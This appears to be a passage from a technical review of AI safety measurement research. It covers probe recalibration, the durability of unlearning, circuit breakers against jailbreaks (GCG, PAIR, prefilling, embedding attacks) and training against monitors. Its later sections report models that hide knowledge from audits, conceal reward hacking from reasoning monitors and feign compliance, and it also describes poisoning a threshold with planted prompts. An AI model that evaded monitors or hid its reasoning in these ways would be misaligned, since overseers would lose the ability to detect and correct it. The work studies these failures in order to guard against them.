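The direct count is no more reliable than the estimate, because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts lie above a 1% threshold, and a count of ten has a standard error of about three. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects nearly all the damage but also flags many score changes that don't matter at the threshold.

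The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common damage is. Suppose 20% of cases are damaged. Out of 1,000 cases, the check would flag about 184 of the 200 damaged ones and 82 of the 800 undamaged ones, so about 69% of its alarms would be correct. It would clear about 735 cases, of which 16, or about 2%, would be damaged. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, only 35% of alarms would be correct.

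| Share of cases damaged | Alarms that are right | Cleared cases that are damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 69% | 2% |
| 66%, as in this test | 95% | 15% |

These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same, which is uncertain because the 156 cases come from only seven updates. Qwen2.5-7B had few damaged cases, and the check missed most of them. It did better at first on the fine-tuned Mistral models, where it flagged 96% of damaged cases and cleared 99% of the rest. But when the researchers removed test prompts that had appeared in one of the training sets, the share it cleared on the safety-trained models fell to 78%, and they don't know why.

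### Repairing a probe

Duan tested a way to repair probes without new labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 probes tested, 111 needed repair, and all 111 met Duan's criterion of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or ending above 0.70. This criterion is fairly lenient, but typical results were much better than it required. Personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Performance got worse when Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, which is consistent with the real map having captured how the activations changed between models.

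Shire and Kim applied this repair and several others to nine of their cases, then measured the false-positive rate. A value of 1 in the last column means the rate is on target.

| Repair | What the developer needs | False-positive rate divided by target |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | 1,000 stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Keep the threshold's rank in live traffic | Unlabelled traffic from before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
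| Rescale activations using training prompts | The probe's original training prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Rescale activations using live traffic | Unlabelled traffic | 4.7 to 24.4 |
| Map activations with ridge regression | Stored prompts run through both models | Off by more than 1.5 times in 9 of 9 |
| Map activations with a rotation | Stored prompts run through both models | Off by more than 1.5 times in 6 of 9 |

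Mapping the activations preserved AUROC here too, but did not reliably fix the threshold. These results are compatible with Duan's, because a repair can restore the order of the scores and still leave them too high or too low.

Rescaling with live traffic fails because it pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold. Half of the probe's training prompts were harmful, so harmless prompts originally scored well below average. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, so subtracting its average instead raises the harmless prompts' scores.

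Keeping the threshold at the same rank depends on the share of harmful traffic staying stable. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts took up more of the top ranks and pushed the threshold higher. On one dataset, the probe then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold is the simplest and most accurate of these repairs. It restores the false-positive rate but not always the original detection rate. After the largest Mistral failure, the repaired probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. If the detection rate is too low, the developer can retrain the probe on labelled examples. In Duan's tests, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

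Another option is to build a probe that tolerates updates from the start. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples and train the probe on that description. Their probes kept more of their performance after updates than standard probes did. They still occasionally failed to transfer between models, even when the new model's activations contained the property being probed for.

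An operator who re-sets a threshold using stored prompts has to keep those prompts secure. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, only ten may score above the threshold. If someone slips in ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those become the ten, and the threshold rises above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic for which the operator set the threshold. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous October 2026 submission in which re-setting the threshold on harmless prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

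## Follow-up tests of unlearning and circuit breakers

An unlearned model can pass its tests before release and regain the missing knowledge after half an hour of fine-tuning. To find out whether a developer could have predicted this, researchers measure the unlearned model, retrain it briefly, and check whether the measurement predicted what knowledge it regained. They often retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test on others, so that the model can't learn the test answers from the new data. As a control, they give the same retraining to a retain-only model, which was never trained on the forget set, so anything it gains is new learning rather than recovery.

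Much of this work uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. A model can learn about these authors only from this data, and at this scale it takes little compute to train a comparison model on only the data to be retained. A company that wants to remove real knowledge from a large model will rarely have such a comparison model, since the point of unlearning is to avoid training one.

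### Searching for suppressed names

Song and colleagues searched 398 public models for suppressed names with a measurement called J-Access. Decoding activations directly could miss a name if unlearning has changed how the model represents it, so the researchers first multiply each activation by an average Jacobian:

$$z_\ell = C(\bar J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad \bar J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{T,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right]$$

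Here $T$ is a later layer, and $C$ is, as before, the final normalisation followed by the unembedding. The average is over ordinary text and all positions $p'$ at or after $p$. A question that alludes to a forgotten author counts as a hit if any piece of the author's name is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at any of the chosen middle-to-late layers and positions.

Let $A$ be a model's share of hits, counting only questions on which the unlearned model doesn't write the name. J-Access then places the unlearned model on a scale between the original and the retain-only model:

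$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

Suppose the name appears on 60% of these questions in the original model, 10% in the retain-only model and 45% in the unlearned model. The score is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.7, so unlearning has closed only 30% of the gap between the original and retain-only models.

The median across all models was 0.69. In 85% of them, the names turned up more often than in the retain-only model, and in 73% the difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. Results varied widely between methods. IdkNLL, which trains a model to answer "I don't know", had a median of 1.00, so by this measure it had changed only the model's outputs. NPO, which trains a model to avoid the answers it is meant to forget, had a median of 0.00. The signal did not appear for similar invented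 authors who were not in the models' training data, which suggests it isn't an artefact of the decoding.

### What J-Access forecasts

Song and colleagues then retrained a subset of the models, chosen to cover all the methods and different degrees of forgetting. They counted a fact as revived if retraining raised the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from below half of the original model's score to at least half. Excess revival is the revival rate minus that of the retain-only model. They also counted the training steps until the average probability of the correct answers reached half its original level.

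| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| J-Access and excess revival | 0.35 |
| The same, controlling for forgetting and utility scores | 0.33 |
| The same, within each unlearning method | 0.45 |
| Within each method, counting answer words as well as names | 0.71 |
| J-Access and steps to recovery | −0.70 |
| J-Access and excess revival, models that pass the forgetting test | 0.18 |

J-Access predicted the speed of recovery much better than its extent. The correlation within methods shows that the score does more than distinguish good methods from bad ones. The 0.71 result is promising, but it comes from a secondary version of the score.

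The last row matters most for a release decision, because a developer wouldn't normally release a model that fails the ordinary forgetting test. A correlation of 0.18 reduces the typical error of a linear forecast by less than 2%. Models that pass the test probably differ less from one another, which would lower the correlation even if J-Access measured the right thing.

The forecast failed for single facts. Among facts that the model no longer produced, J-Access had an AUROC of 0.504 for predicting which would revive. The probability of the correct answer before retraining did slightly better, at 0.582, and adding J-Access to the other predictors raised their AUROC by 0.0002. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, and that retraining on a few facts reopens it for all of them. Which facts return would then depend mostly on the retraining. This explanation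 fits the results, but the team did not test it directly.

All these forecasts concern models that nobody had trained to lower J-Access.

### Patching activations to measure depth

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) look for remaining knowledge without decoding words. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original, partway through its computation, and test whether the original can still produce the answer.

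They start with the retain-only model. Let $a_\ell$ be the average drop in the log-probability of the answer's tokens when the original model receives the retain-only model's activations at layer $\ell$. Let $b_\ell$ be the drop when the activations come from the unlearned model. If unlearning has removed the knowledge at that layer, $b_\ell$ should be about as large as $a_\ell$. If the knowledge is intact, the original model's later layers can still use it, and $b_\ell$ stays near zero. The depth score is a weighted average of the ratios:

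$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell a_\ell \,\operatorname{clip}(b_\ell/a_\ell,\,0,\,1)}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

The sum covers only layers where $a_\ell$ is above 0.05, because the other layers contain little knowledge to remove. For two layers with $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (0.5, 0.4)$, the score is 0.9/3, or 0.3. Lee and colleagues average this score over all the facts.

To check the scale, they scored 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set, which got 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00 respectively. They then compared 30 models that had seen the forget set with 30 that hadn't. The depth score separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.971, and the best cutoff was 0.77. Direct decoding reached an AUROC of 0.927. CKA, which measures overall similarity between activations, reached only 0.648, because unlearning can rearrange activations without removing knowledge.

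Direct decoding can be misleading. For one model that had learned to avoid the answer "historical fiction", decoding the activations gave an erasure score of 0.80, but the depth score was 0.21. The original model could still use activations that the unembedding couldn't decode.

Song and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.72 between the depth score and J-Access, so two very different measurements broadly agree. They also compared both measurements with revival after retraining in five groups of models. GradDiff trains a model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set. RMU pushes the activations for forgotten material toward a random direction, and IdkDPO trains a model to prefer "I don't know".

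| Models | J-Access | Depth score | Facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0% |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.0% |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

The same method appears at both ends of the table, so its settings matter at least as much as the choice of method. But the table is an easy test, because the researchers picked the GradDiff and RMU models for their very high or very low depth scores. A developer is more likely to need a forecast for models with scores in between.

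Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could use the depth score instead of repeated relearning tests, because one epoch of relearning barely changes it. But the score could stay the same while the model's answers recovered, so its stability alone doesn't make it a good forecast.

Without a retain-only model, a developer can still use the depth score to compare candidate models by averaging $b_\ell$ alone. This average ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did, with a correlation of 0.994. However, the 0.77 cutoff no longer applies, so the developer can't tell whether the best candidate is good enough.

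### Does a bigger change last longer?

If shallow unlearning is easy to reverse, one might expect larger changes to last longer. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, report evidence for this. At each layer they find the two main directions in which the original model's activations vary, and locate the average activation in that plane before and after unlearning. The mean shift over $L$ layers is

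$$D = \frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert p_\ell^{\text{unlearned}} - p_\ell^{\text{original}}\rVert$$

where $p_\ell$ is the pair of coordinates. The table shows results for Yi-6B, which originally scored 79% on the forget set and 66% on the retain set. Gradient ascent simply raises the loss on the forget set, while WAGLE restricts the changes to the most influential weights.

| Method and learning rate | Shift on forget set | Shift on retain set | Forget-set accuracy, before and after retraining | Retain-set accuracy, before and after | Retraining data |
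|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 17% → 81% | 14% → 65% | Forget set |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 9% → 80% | 6% → 65% | Forget set |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 133 | 121 | 0% → 2% | 0% → 2% | Forget set |
| WAGLE, 0.00002 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 38% → 47% | 56% → 58% | Retain set |
| WAGLE, 0.00004 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 28% → 32% | 51% → 54% | Unrelated text |

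Among the gradient-ascent runs, the size of the shift predicted whether retraining would work. But the model with the largest shift also lost its other abilities, and retraining didn't restore those either. A developer would have rejected that model without measuring the shift.

The WAGLE runs are closer to useful unlearning, though retain-set accuracy still fell by 10 to 14 points. One of them had about the same shift as a gradient-ascent run that recovered completely (11.8 against 11.5), so the size of the shift can't explain why the WAGLE model's knowledge didn't return. The retraining data might explain it. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on the forget set restored knowledge fastest, but they never retrained these WAGLE models on it.

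*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) seems to point the other way. Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times on questions about hazardous knowledge. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then fine-tuned the model to recover the knowledge. Accuracy rose again, but at most to its level at the 0.1% mark. For example, if accuracy had fallen from 60% to 50% by that point and to 30% by the end, fine-tuning could raise it to at most 50%.

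The developer can make this forecast from the training log alone. However, the researchers found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error. It was the highest value at which the pattern held in these runs, and it may be different for other models or kinds of knowledge.

Their explanation starts from the weight update. In a linear layer, the update for one token is the product of the incoming activation $x$ and the gradient $g$ at the layer's output, so the overlap between the updates for two facts is

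$$\cos(gx^\top,\, g'x'^\top) = \cos(g,g')\,\cos(x,x')$$

Much of $x$ and $g$ encodes general information, such as the fact that the sentence is about a capital city. In a small Llama model, an update meant to unlearn that Paris is the capital of France affected the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as it affected the Paris fact. Fine-tuning on other facts repairs these general features because those facts also use them, and this restores the forgotten knowledge.

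To avoid the damage, CIR removes the general part before computing the update. It subtracts from $x$ the component along the average activation, then those along the 24 main directions of variation. It does the same to $g$ with 36 directions. The researchers stopped CIR when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. They allowed the other methods 3%, because at 0.1% none of those had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. After up to 100 epochs of retraining on other facts from the same field, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best alternative for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity. The ratios are this large partly because the alternatives had almost no lasting effect. CIR's results improved little when the researchers let it do more damage, which supports their account.

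### Where the weights change

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention's durability depends on which weights it changes, which could reconcile these findings. During retraining, the gradient for weight $W_{ij}$ is proportional to the activation of input $j$. If ordinary text doesn't activate that input, retraining on ordinary text can't undo a change to the weight.

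Their predictor, the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG), measures how well the changes are placed. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of input $j$ on forget-set and retain-set text. Each weight gets two importance scores:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

With $D_{ij}$ for the squared change in each weight, the predictor is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

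In an example with two weights of equal size, the forget set activates the first weight's input four times as strongly as the retain set does, and both sets activate the second's equally. $F$ is then (4, 1) and $R$ is (0.25, 1). Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73. Changing both equally gives 0, and making both changes ten times as large also gives 0, although the model is then ten times as far from the original.

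Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B until the weights had moved nearly as far as under their pruning method, which sets selected weights to zero. The noise barely reduced the model's knowledge of cybersecurity (58.3% to 56.2%), so retraining had little to restore. A predictor based on how far the weights moved would have rated the noised model as robust. The noised model's FRAG was 0.004, compared with 0.092 for the pruned model.

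The researchers measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, the share of an answer the model can complete word for word when given the rest. Across 30 working TOFU models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made by the researchers' own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. The next table shows averages over three sizes of forget set for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A retain-only model had a utility of 0.60.

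| Method | Distance | FRAG × 100 | Utility before retraining | Rise in extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.49 | 0.205 |
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.318 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.56 | 0.637 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.49 | 0.113 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.38 | 0.049 |

Across the five methods, FRAG predicts recovery no better than distance does, as both have a rank correlation of −0.6 with it. On a 3-billion-parameter model, distance does better (−0.6 against −0.3). FRAG's advantage in the full comparison must therefore come largely from differences between forget-set sizes. Among NPO, GradDiff and RMU, a higher FRAG score is even associated with more recovery, though the scores differ very little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates pruning from methods that change every weight slightly, but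 hardly ranks those methods against one another. Most developers use methods of this second kind.

### How far the findings agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how badly the models were damaged. Sondej and Yang studied models whose loss had risen by a few percent at most, while the largest shift in Xu and colleagues' experiments occurred in a model that no longer worked. Slight damage to general features is easy to repair because so much text involves them, but brief retraining can't rebuild a ruined model. Damage could therefore make forgetting less durable when it is slight but more durable when it is extreme.

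Xu and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check of Chen's argument. The ratio of the shift on the forget set to the shift on the retain set is 1.1 to 1.4 for gradient ascent, and 1.9 and 3.1 for WAGLE, where the knowledge mostly did not return. This is consistent with well-targeted changes lasting longer, but it is only weak evidence because the retraining data differed between the two methods.

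One disagreement remains between Chen and colleagues' results and Sondej and Yang's rule. Pruning lowered utility on the small Llama model by about a third, yet the model recovered little of the forgotten material. RMU preserved utility best, but the model recovered the most after it. Under the rule, RMU should have led to less recovery than pruning. The retraining may explain this, since Chen and colleagues mostly retrained for one epoch and Sondej and Yang for up to 100. Chen and colleagues also found that models recover the knowledge after enough epochs, whichever method was used. Retraining the pruned models for up to 100 epochs would show whether their advantage lasts.

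A forecast also has to specify the attack. After unlearning, one of Chen and colleagues' RMU models had an extraction strength of 0.035. Retraining on either the retain set or the forget set alone left it below 0.04, but retraining on both raised it to 0.461. Switching the optimiser to plain gradient descent prevented any recovery, even at a higher learning rate. A developer who tried only the weaker attacks would have ranked this model among the most robust.

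FRAG takes about 25 seconds on the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30 minutes for the shortest attack. A developer with a single model might as well run the attack. The time saved matters when the developer has dozens of candidates or many attacks to try on each.

### Matching outputs is not enough

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned model can give the same outputs as a retrained one on all the data and still have different activations. One can build such a model with the change of coordinates that Murphy and Brostow describe, which applies an invertible matrix to the retrained model's activations and undoes it in the next layer's weights. This restores no forgotten information, because only the coordinates change. The theorem therefore shows that matching outputs are not enough to show that an unlearned model has the same activations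 as a retrained one, but it doesn't show that a model with different activations still holds the knowledge.

The researchers took image classifiers that had unlearned one class of picture, and others trained without that class, and retrained each on five examples from it. They counted the epochs until each model recognised 90% of new examples. Seven of the ten models trained without the class reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. Models unlearned with the SSD method took 25 to 35 epochs, and two of the three unlearned with POUR-D took 15 or 16. In output tests, the unlearning had appeared successful in all of these unlearned models.

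But mismatched activations did not reliably predict recovery. Models unlearned with Amnesiac never reached 90%, although their activations were much less like those of retrained models (a CKA of 0.09, compared with about 0.6 for SSD and POUR-D). CKA also performed poorly in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Yong and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the recovery times may not apply to language models.

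### Before unlearning begins

All these predictors need a model that has already undergone unlearning, so they help a developer choose between finished models but not decide whether to attempt unlearning. Some of the quantities they use can be computed beforehand. Sondej and Yang's overlap between updates requires only the original model. If unlearning a set of facts would disturb many facts the developer wants to keep, durable forgetting will probably be hard. Chen and colleagues also compute $F$ and $R$ from the original model. If few inputs respond more strongly to the forget set than to other text, there are few good places to make the change. Neither group used these quantities to forecast difficulty, so both ideas still need testing.

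Results may also depend on the kind of fact being unlearned. In one of Lee and colleagues' IdkNLL models, the average depth score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, titles and descriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a yes-or-no answer but has no connection with a person's name. A developer could use such a result to choose a different method for names before unlearning starts, although the yes-or-no average is based on only 21 questions.

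### How circuit breakers reroute activations

Circuit breakers use similar training to stop harmful answers. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tune another copy through small added matrices. They train on a set of harmful answers and a retain set of ordinary conversations. A model that refuses well would seldom produce the harmful activations they want to change, so they remove the user's request and train on the harmful answer alone. For Llama-3, they also add refusals to the retain set so that the model keeps refusing.

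At each training step, the two copies process the same harmful text $x_s$. The rerouting loss is the cosine similarity between their activations, cut off at zero:

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big)$$

This pushes the new activations away from the old ones until they are perpendicular. On a retain-set text $x_r$, a second loss keeps the activations where they were:

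$$L_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\rVert$$

The total loss changes over the $T$ steps of training:

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

At the start, all the weight is on rerouting. By the end, the two losses count equally.

A low rerouting loss doesn't prove that the harmful information is gone. Suppose training leaves the old activation in place and adds a perpendicular vector ten times as long. The cosine between the old and new activations falls to $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, even though nothing was removed. Sondej and Yang observed that training on the cosine tends to make activations longer. They replaced the cosine with the dot product, which doesn't fall when training adds a perpendicular vector, and found that this did less damage for the same amount of unlearning.

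### Circuit-breaker results since 2024

The original results for circuit breaking looked strong across very different attacks. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with before and after. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. In the embedding attack, the attacker directly optimises the vectors that represent the input.

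| Attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |

Later work found that embedding attacks can get past circuit breakers and similar defences, as Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) note in *AnchorRep*. The 2024 results therefore overestimated how robust these defences are.

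Wertheizer and colleagues also found a side effect that the original evaluation had missed. In their tests, circuit breakers on Llama-3 blocked every attack carried over from other models, but the model also gave gibberish answers to 77% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On Mistral, the figure was 22%. Scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test that Zou and colleagues had used, fell by only 0.18 points on Llama-3 and 0.01 on Mistral, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the models were fine.

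### Predictors that could be tested on circuit breakers

Song, Lee and Chen's groups validated their predictors on unlearned models, not on circuit breakers trained to stop harmful answers. Sondej and Yang came closer to testing circuit breakers when they used the circuit-breaker loss to unlearn hazardous knowledge. That loss caused far more disruption than CIR and had little lasting effect, as their 0.1% rule would suggest. On cybersecurity questions, the retain loss reversed the unlearning partway through training. But they tested whether knowledge came back after retraining, while a circuit breaker mainly has to withstand adversarial prompts.

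The depth score looks easiest to adapt. A researcher could copy activations from the circuit-broken model into the original while both process a harmful answer, and check whether the original can still continue the answer. If it can, the harmful content is still in the activations and an attacker may find a way to use it. FRAG could also work with harmful answers in place of the forget set, but its argument concerns attackers who fine-tune the model, and gives no clear reason to expect FRAG to predict whether attacks through the prompt will succeed.

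Similarity between two models might help predict whether attacks developed on one will work on the other. Wertheizer and colleagues used CKA to measure how similar pairs of unprotected models' activations were on harmful prompts, then correlated this with the success of transferred GCG attacks. The rank correlation was 0.91 within a model family but −0.34 between families. A developer could perhaps use CKA to judge which models in the same family are the most likely sources of successful attacks, but a low CKA with a model from another family is not evidence that its attacks will fail.

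## Experiments on gaming the predictors

Most of the forecasts so far concerned models that nobody had tuned to score well on the predictor. But a developer who knows that a low J-Access score goes with slower recovery has a reason to lower the score. The developer could train the model to score lower, or make many versions and release the one with the lowest score. An outside supplier may also want a model to pass a check that it should fail. Choosing among versions usually improves the real outcome, though by less than predicted. Training against a predictor can improve the score while making the outcome worse.

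### Training against J-Access

Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the usual unlearning objective:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda L_{\text{access}}$$

Here $L_{\text{access}}$ is high when the audit's decoding can find the forgotten names in the model's activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers trained three models at each of three weights and measured how many forgotten facts came back after relearning. The depth score is the activation-patching measure from the previous section, where 1 means the knowledge is gone.

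| Penalty weight | J-Access | Depth score | Utility | Facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more facts came back after retraining, so the lower score was misleading. On a line fitted to the five groups of models in the previous section, a drop of 0.12 in J-Access corresponds to about 17 percentage points less revival, but here revival rose by 10 points. The slope is rough because the researchers had chosen most of those models for their extreme depth scores.

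The depth score hardly changed, so the penalty doesn't seem to have removed any knowledge. The deeply unlearned GradDiff and RMU models also had low J-Access scores, but their depth scores were close to 1 and hardly any of their facts revived. A low J-Access score is therefore a good sign if it comes from removing knowledge, but we can conclude little from it if a penalty on J-Access produced it.

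Song and colleagues conclude that the penalised models hid the knowledge from the audit. This explains why J-Access fell while depth stayed flat, but it doesn't fully explain why recovery rose, since hiding the knowledge should have left recovery about the same. Recovery may have risen because the penalty also damaged general abilities, as the drop in utility suggests. Sondej and Yang found that retraining easily repairs this kind of damage and brings forgotten facts back with it. The depth score didn't predict the rise in recovery either.

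The size of the rise is uncertain because the experiment used only three models per setting and one benchmark of invented authors. But recovery didn't improve at either penalty weight, so the experiment gives developers no reason to use J-Access as a training target.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google encountered a similar problem with a different signal, the model's written reasoning. Developers often read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which the model gets a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

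Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

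If the 26% means that the number of hacks grew by that much, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the 100 and would have mentioned 80 of the 126, so the number it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted hacking terms would still have shown a large improvement.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway because hacking earned reward.

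Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents obscure how well aligned the current models are. Observers may miss bad behaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Later models could also pick up the misleading style if a developer starts their training with the affected reasoning. Redwood Research adds that the conclusions of Anthropic's risk report don't depend much on being able to monitor reasoning.

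A short trial of such a penalty can look encouraging. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI reported that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation pressure was low, but that under enough pressure the models learned to hide their intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that developers should train only on the final output and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour, because any training pressure on that signal makes it less useful.

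Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had learned to cheat without alerting a reasoning monitor during training on programming problems. Further training meant to restore informative reasoning reduced the cheating and raised the share of problems the model really solved from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor also became better at catching the remaining cheats, with few false alarms. But a developer would first have to notice that the reasoning had become misleading, which the monitor's readings wouldn't reveal.

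### Training against probes

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from September that used probes as the only signal for changing behaviour. To reduce harmful answers, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that no longer refused. To reduce lying, they trained Qwen3-14B. At each step the model wrote its own answers, and a probe scored every token's activation $h_t$, with a positive score $z(h_t)$ indicating harm or dishonesty. For a single probe and $N$ tokens, the loss was

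$$L = \frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ 1+z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second compares the two models' token probabilities on ordinary instructions to keep the new model close to the original.

When the researchers kept the probe fixed throughout training, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which grades how much an answer helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved in the same direction until both were on the probe's harmless side. A new probe could still separate the two groups, as with the accidental shifts after ordinary updates.

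In the other main version of the experiment, the researchers refitted the probe after each step, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations. A general shift in activations then brings no lasting benefit, because the refitted probe adjusts to it. Harmful answers became much less common. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. General ability stayed close to its original level.

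The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models. On the models trained against refitted probes, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.99 on the original models. The researchers also checked the harmfulness models trained against unchanged probes.

| Probe used in training | Harmful answers | Fresh probe's AUROC, Mistral | Fresh probe's AUROC, Llama |
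|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Common | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear, unchanged | Still common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear, refitted | Much less common | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Set of non-linear probes, unchanged | Still common | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Set of non-linear probes, refitted | Much less common | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The property stayed readable in every case, which is good news for monitoring. But a fresh probe gets the same AUROC whether training fixed the behaviour or only got past the old probe, so a developer has to look at the model's answers to tell which happened.

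The fresh probes were also tested mainly on stored examples from the same dataset as their training data, not on the trained model's own answers. Results on other data were mostly similar. The main exception was honesty on MASK, where the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and fell to between 0.69 and 0.72. These results are AUROCs, which don't show how many cases a probe would catch at a low false-positive rate.

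The models trained on harmfulness behaved better, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often changed the subject, pretended to comply without giving anything usable, or wrote disrupted text, especially on Mistral. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The honesty training had no such side effect, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent.

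### What could reconcile the results

The study's results with an unchanged probe were much like the J-Access result, in that the score improved and the problem remained. Refitting is therefore probably an important part of the difference. J-Access applies a fixed decoding rule, and a model can satisfy it by moving the information somewhere the rule doesn't cover. A refitted probe uses whatever currently separates the labelled examples, so it is harder to avoid without changing what the model writes.

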